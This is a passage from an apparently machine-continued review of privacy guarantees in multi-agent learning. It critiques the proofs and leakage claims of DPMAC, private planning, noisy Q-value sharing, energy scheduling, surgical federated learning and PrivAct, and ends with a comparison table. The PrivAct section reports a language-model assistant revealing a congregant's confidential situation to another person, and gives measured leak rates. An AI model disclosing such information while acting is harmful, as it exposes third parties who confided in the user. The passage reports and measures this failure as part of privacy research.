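Even the stronger guarantee of Zhao and colleagues covers only one episode. Protecting a 40-step episode at the same ε as a single step requires noise with about 6.3 times the standard deviation, and the total privacy loss still grows with every new episode.

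The proof also assumes that each message draws on a random subset of the agent's past steps and goes to a random subset of the other agents. But in the published pseudocode, each message depends on the current step and goes to all the other agents.

The sampling must also be very sparse. With δ = 0.0001, the theorem's conditions hold only if a message uses at most this share of the agent's stored steps:

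| ε for one step | Largest share of stored steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 410 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 35,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 3.5 million |

An episode of the chasing task has 40 steps, and the agents' replay buffers hold 10,000 steps. Even a message based on a single step from a full buffer would therefore break the conditions at ε = 0.1 and 0.01. The same noise might satisfy some bound, but this theorem does not prove the reported values. A proof without sampling is possible, but it would need a separate noise calculation.

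DPMAC also keeps a central learner. During training, its critics take every agent's observations and actions as input, and the noise protects only the messages. This could suit one company whose vehicles communicate over an open radio channel, but not rival companies that refuse to pool their data. Zhao and colleagues also prove that some games in which players weigh reward against privacy have a Nash equilibrium, but they do not prove that learning agents would reach it.

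### Plans that barely need the messages

Agents can also limit how much privacy hurts their performance by depending less on one another. In *Differential Privacy in Cooperative Multiagent Planning*, Chen, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) studied teams that have to reach a goal while avoiding certain situations. A trusted planner knows how every agent moves and computes all the policies in advance. While the team works, the agents report their locations to each other, but some of these reports are deliberately false.

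Each reported position must be one that the agent could have reached from its previous reported position, so the false route looks plausible. Suppose an agent has five possible next positions and ε = 1 protects up to three positions on its route. If its true position is among the five, the agent reports that position 26% of the time and each of the other four 18.5% of the time, so the reports contain very little information about its true route.

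In one simulation, two agents had to pass each other through narrow corridors. Ordinary policies succeeded 99% of the time with truthful reports but only 13% with false reports at ε = 1. Chen and colleagues then penalised total correlation, a measure of how much the agents' movements depend on one another, and the new policies succeeded 92% of the time with false reports. In another simulation, four servers had to coordinate their repairs, and the success rate stayed above 87% at the strongest privacy level.

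These policies work because each agent can mostly ignore what the others say. Chen and colleagues note that some tasks may have no such solution. They also prove a lower bound on the success rate under false reports, but for the corridor task at ε = 1 that bound is zero for any route of two or more steps, so the evidence for the 92% comes only from the simulation.

The bound of ε = 1 applies to two routes that differ in three positions. If they differ in 30, ε rises to 10, so the guarantee for a whole route is weaker. The planner also has to know every agent's model, which rival operators might not want to disclose.

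### Noise that fades

In *Privacy-preserved Fully Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Social Systems*, Qiao, Zhang and colleagues describe a system with no central party. Networked agents exchange Q-values with their neighbours and add Laplace noise to every value they send. Constant noise would keep disturbing the averages, so the noise scale shrinks with each step t as s · q^t, where q is less than 1.

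Qiao and colleagues prove that the agents come to agree and that their average Q-values approach the correct ones in expectation. But the privacy bound for a single step is

ε = d / (s · q^t)

where d is the largest difference between Q-values that the noise should hide. With d = s and q = 0.99, ε is 1 at the start, about 150 after 500 steps and about 23,000 after 1,000. By then, an eavesdropper can read the Q-values almost exactly. These late values are also the ones that contain the most about what the agent has learned, so the protection is strongest when there is least to protect.

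### Homes, markets and hospitals

Applied studies often claim privacy without giving any bound on how much information can leak. *MARL-iDR* (2023), a system that pays households to cut their electricity use at busy times, is described as private because participants exchange no information with one another. But someone still has to measure a household's use to pay it for cutting back.

*Cooperative Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Privacy-Preserving Load Scheduling in a Residential Microgrid* (Qin, Dong and colleagues, 2021) gives each household an agent that controls its air conditioning and car charging. The agents share one reward, the negative cost of generating power for all households. As in value decomposition networks, the joint value is the sum of the households' values. Each household keeps its observations local, but for every 15-minute step it sends a central trainer its value and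 a ratio measuring how much its policy has changed.

In simulations with ten households and real consumption data, this cut costs to 58.2, compared with 65.4 for independent learners. Most of the saving came from lower generation costs, but the cost of adjusting the generators' output also fell by half.

Qin and colleagues say that the values do not reveal private information, but they give no ε and test no attack. Each value depends on seven private readings, including the room temperature and the time when the car will leave. The trainer needs only the sum of the values and the product of the ratios, which can be computed by adding their logarithms. The households could therefore hide their individual numbers by secret sharing, as in privacy-engineered value decomposition.

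Other energy studies offer formal protection. *Privacy-Aware Load Ensemble Control* (Hassan, Deka and Dvorkin, 2021) adds differential privacy to a model that controls many electrical loads together, to protect the probabilities that describe how participants' consumption changes. *A Review of Scalable and Privacy-Preserving Multi-Agent Frameworks for Distributed Energy Resources* (2024) lists a differentially private deep reinforcement learning method for charging electric cars.

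*Privacy Preserving Distributed Energy Trading* (2020) describes a cryptographic market for trading electricity between neighbours, in which agents compute a price together without disclosing their generation or demand. The paper proves that the market is private, that agents do not lose by taking part, and that they have no reason to lie. The learning systems above lack the last two properties. *Privacy-Preserving Peer-to-Peer Energy Trading via Hybrid Secure Computations* (2025) combines homomorphic encryption with secret sharing, so that agents reach the exact solution without a trusted third party. Both systems solve a known trading problem rather than learn from experience. They hide the inputs, but trading partners still learn how much they buy from each other.

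Hafeez, Mulkana and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Deep Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Robotic-Assisted Surgery*, combine federated learning, differential privacy, homomorphic encryption and secure aggregation. They use a default ε of 1 and report 60% less privacy leakage than central training, with accuracy within 1.5%. Their evidence comes from three simulated hospitals with 100 synthetic samples each.

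The value of ε is not justified, because the algorithm adds noise to the gradients without clipping them first, so a single patient's data could change an update by any amount. Hafeez and colleagues also calculate ε as α / (2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and α must be greater than 1. With σ = 0.1, which is within the range they tested, this gives an ε above 50 for a single release, and training took 50 rounds.

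The 60% is a reduction in a score of their own, which estimates how much the policy's parameters depend on the data. They combine it with two other terms into an overall score:

0.3 · (1 − leakage) + 0.4 · divergence + 0.3 · e^(−ε)

Divergence measures how far the hospitals' policies differ from the shared one, so a hospital with unusual patients would raise the privacy score, even though its policy may reveal more about those patients. The encryption also has a gap, because the party that combines the uploads also decrypts the result. If it holds the private key, it could decrypt each hospital's upload separately.

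### Evidence from real use

All the learning systems above ran in simulators. Some used real records. For example, Hassan and colleagues analysed demand-response events in a New York University microgrid. But replaying records does not show how people or rivals would react to a live system.

None of these studies reports a system that rival operators run together, though companies may use such systems without publishing anything. The closest example of large-scale use is Google's phone keyboard, but it belongs to one company and predicts words instead of controlling interacting agents.

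Long-term use would also test the guarantees in ways short simulations do not. Privacy losses would keep adding up, and agents would break down, join late and report false data, which most of these simulations leave out.

### Agents that disclose things while acting

Language-model agents can leak private information without any attack on their training, by mentioning it to the wrong person. In an example from *PrivAct* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026), an assistant to a member of the clergy answers a congregant's general question about the community by revealing another member's confidential situation. The paper's method trains a group of agents to draft, check and refine a reply, and rewards them for being helpful only if the reply reveals none of the listed secrets. With one model, 11.4% of replies leaked something, compared with 23.7% for a system of agents that filters information, and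 the replies were almost equally helpful. These averages do not measure the risk over repeated use. In further tests with six arrangements of the agents, at least one of ten sampled replies leaked for 24% to 36% of requests. Another language model judged what counted as a leak, so these are measured rates and not a bound on what an agent might reveal.

### The systems compared

The table lists only what each study proved or measured. "Others" means the other agents and anyone who intercepts their messages.

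| System | What the guarantee covers | Protection from | Reported ε | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPDAC (Ahmed and Ghasemi) | One ranking, if observations do not overlap | Server and others | 0.56 to 2.56 | Slight loss from noise in the two-agent coin game |
| DPMAC (Zhao and colleagues) | Messages of one step or one episode, if sampling is sparse enough | Others, but not the central trainer | 0.01 to 1 | Little loss on most tasks; near failure on chasing at 0.01 per episode |
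| Private planning (Chen and colleagues) | Up to three positions on a route | Others, but not the planner | 1 | 92% success, against 99% for ordinary policies with truthful reports |
| Noisy Q-values (Qiao and colleagues) | Q-values sent at one step | Outside eavesdroppers | Grows without limit | Correct values in expectation |
| Privacy-engineered value decomposition (Gohari and colleagues) | One stored episode | Outsiders who watch the agents | 2.90 | About 80% of the original win rate |
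| Household scheduling (Qin and colleagues) | Nothing proved | No one | None | Costs 11% lower than with independent learning |
| Surgical robots (Hafeez and colleagues) | Nothing proved, because gradients are not clipped | No one | 1 (unsupported) | Accuracy within 1.5% of central training |
| PrivAct (Cheng and colleagues) | Nothing proved; 11.4% of replies leaked | No one | None | Helpfulness 0.6 points below the filtering system |
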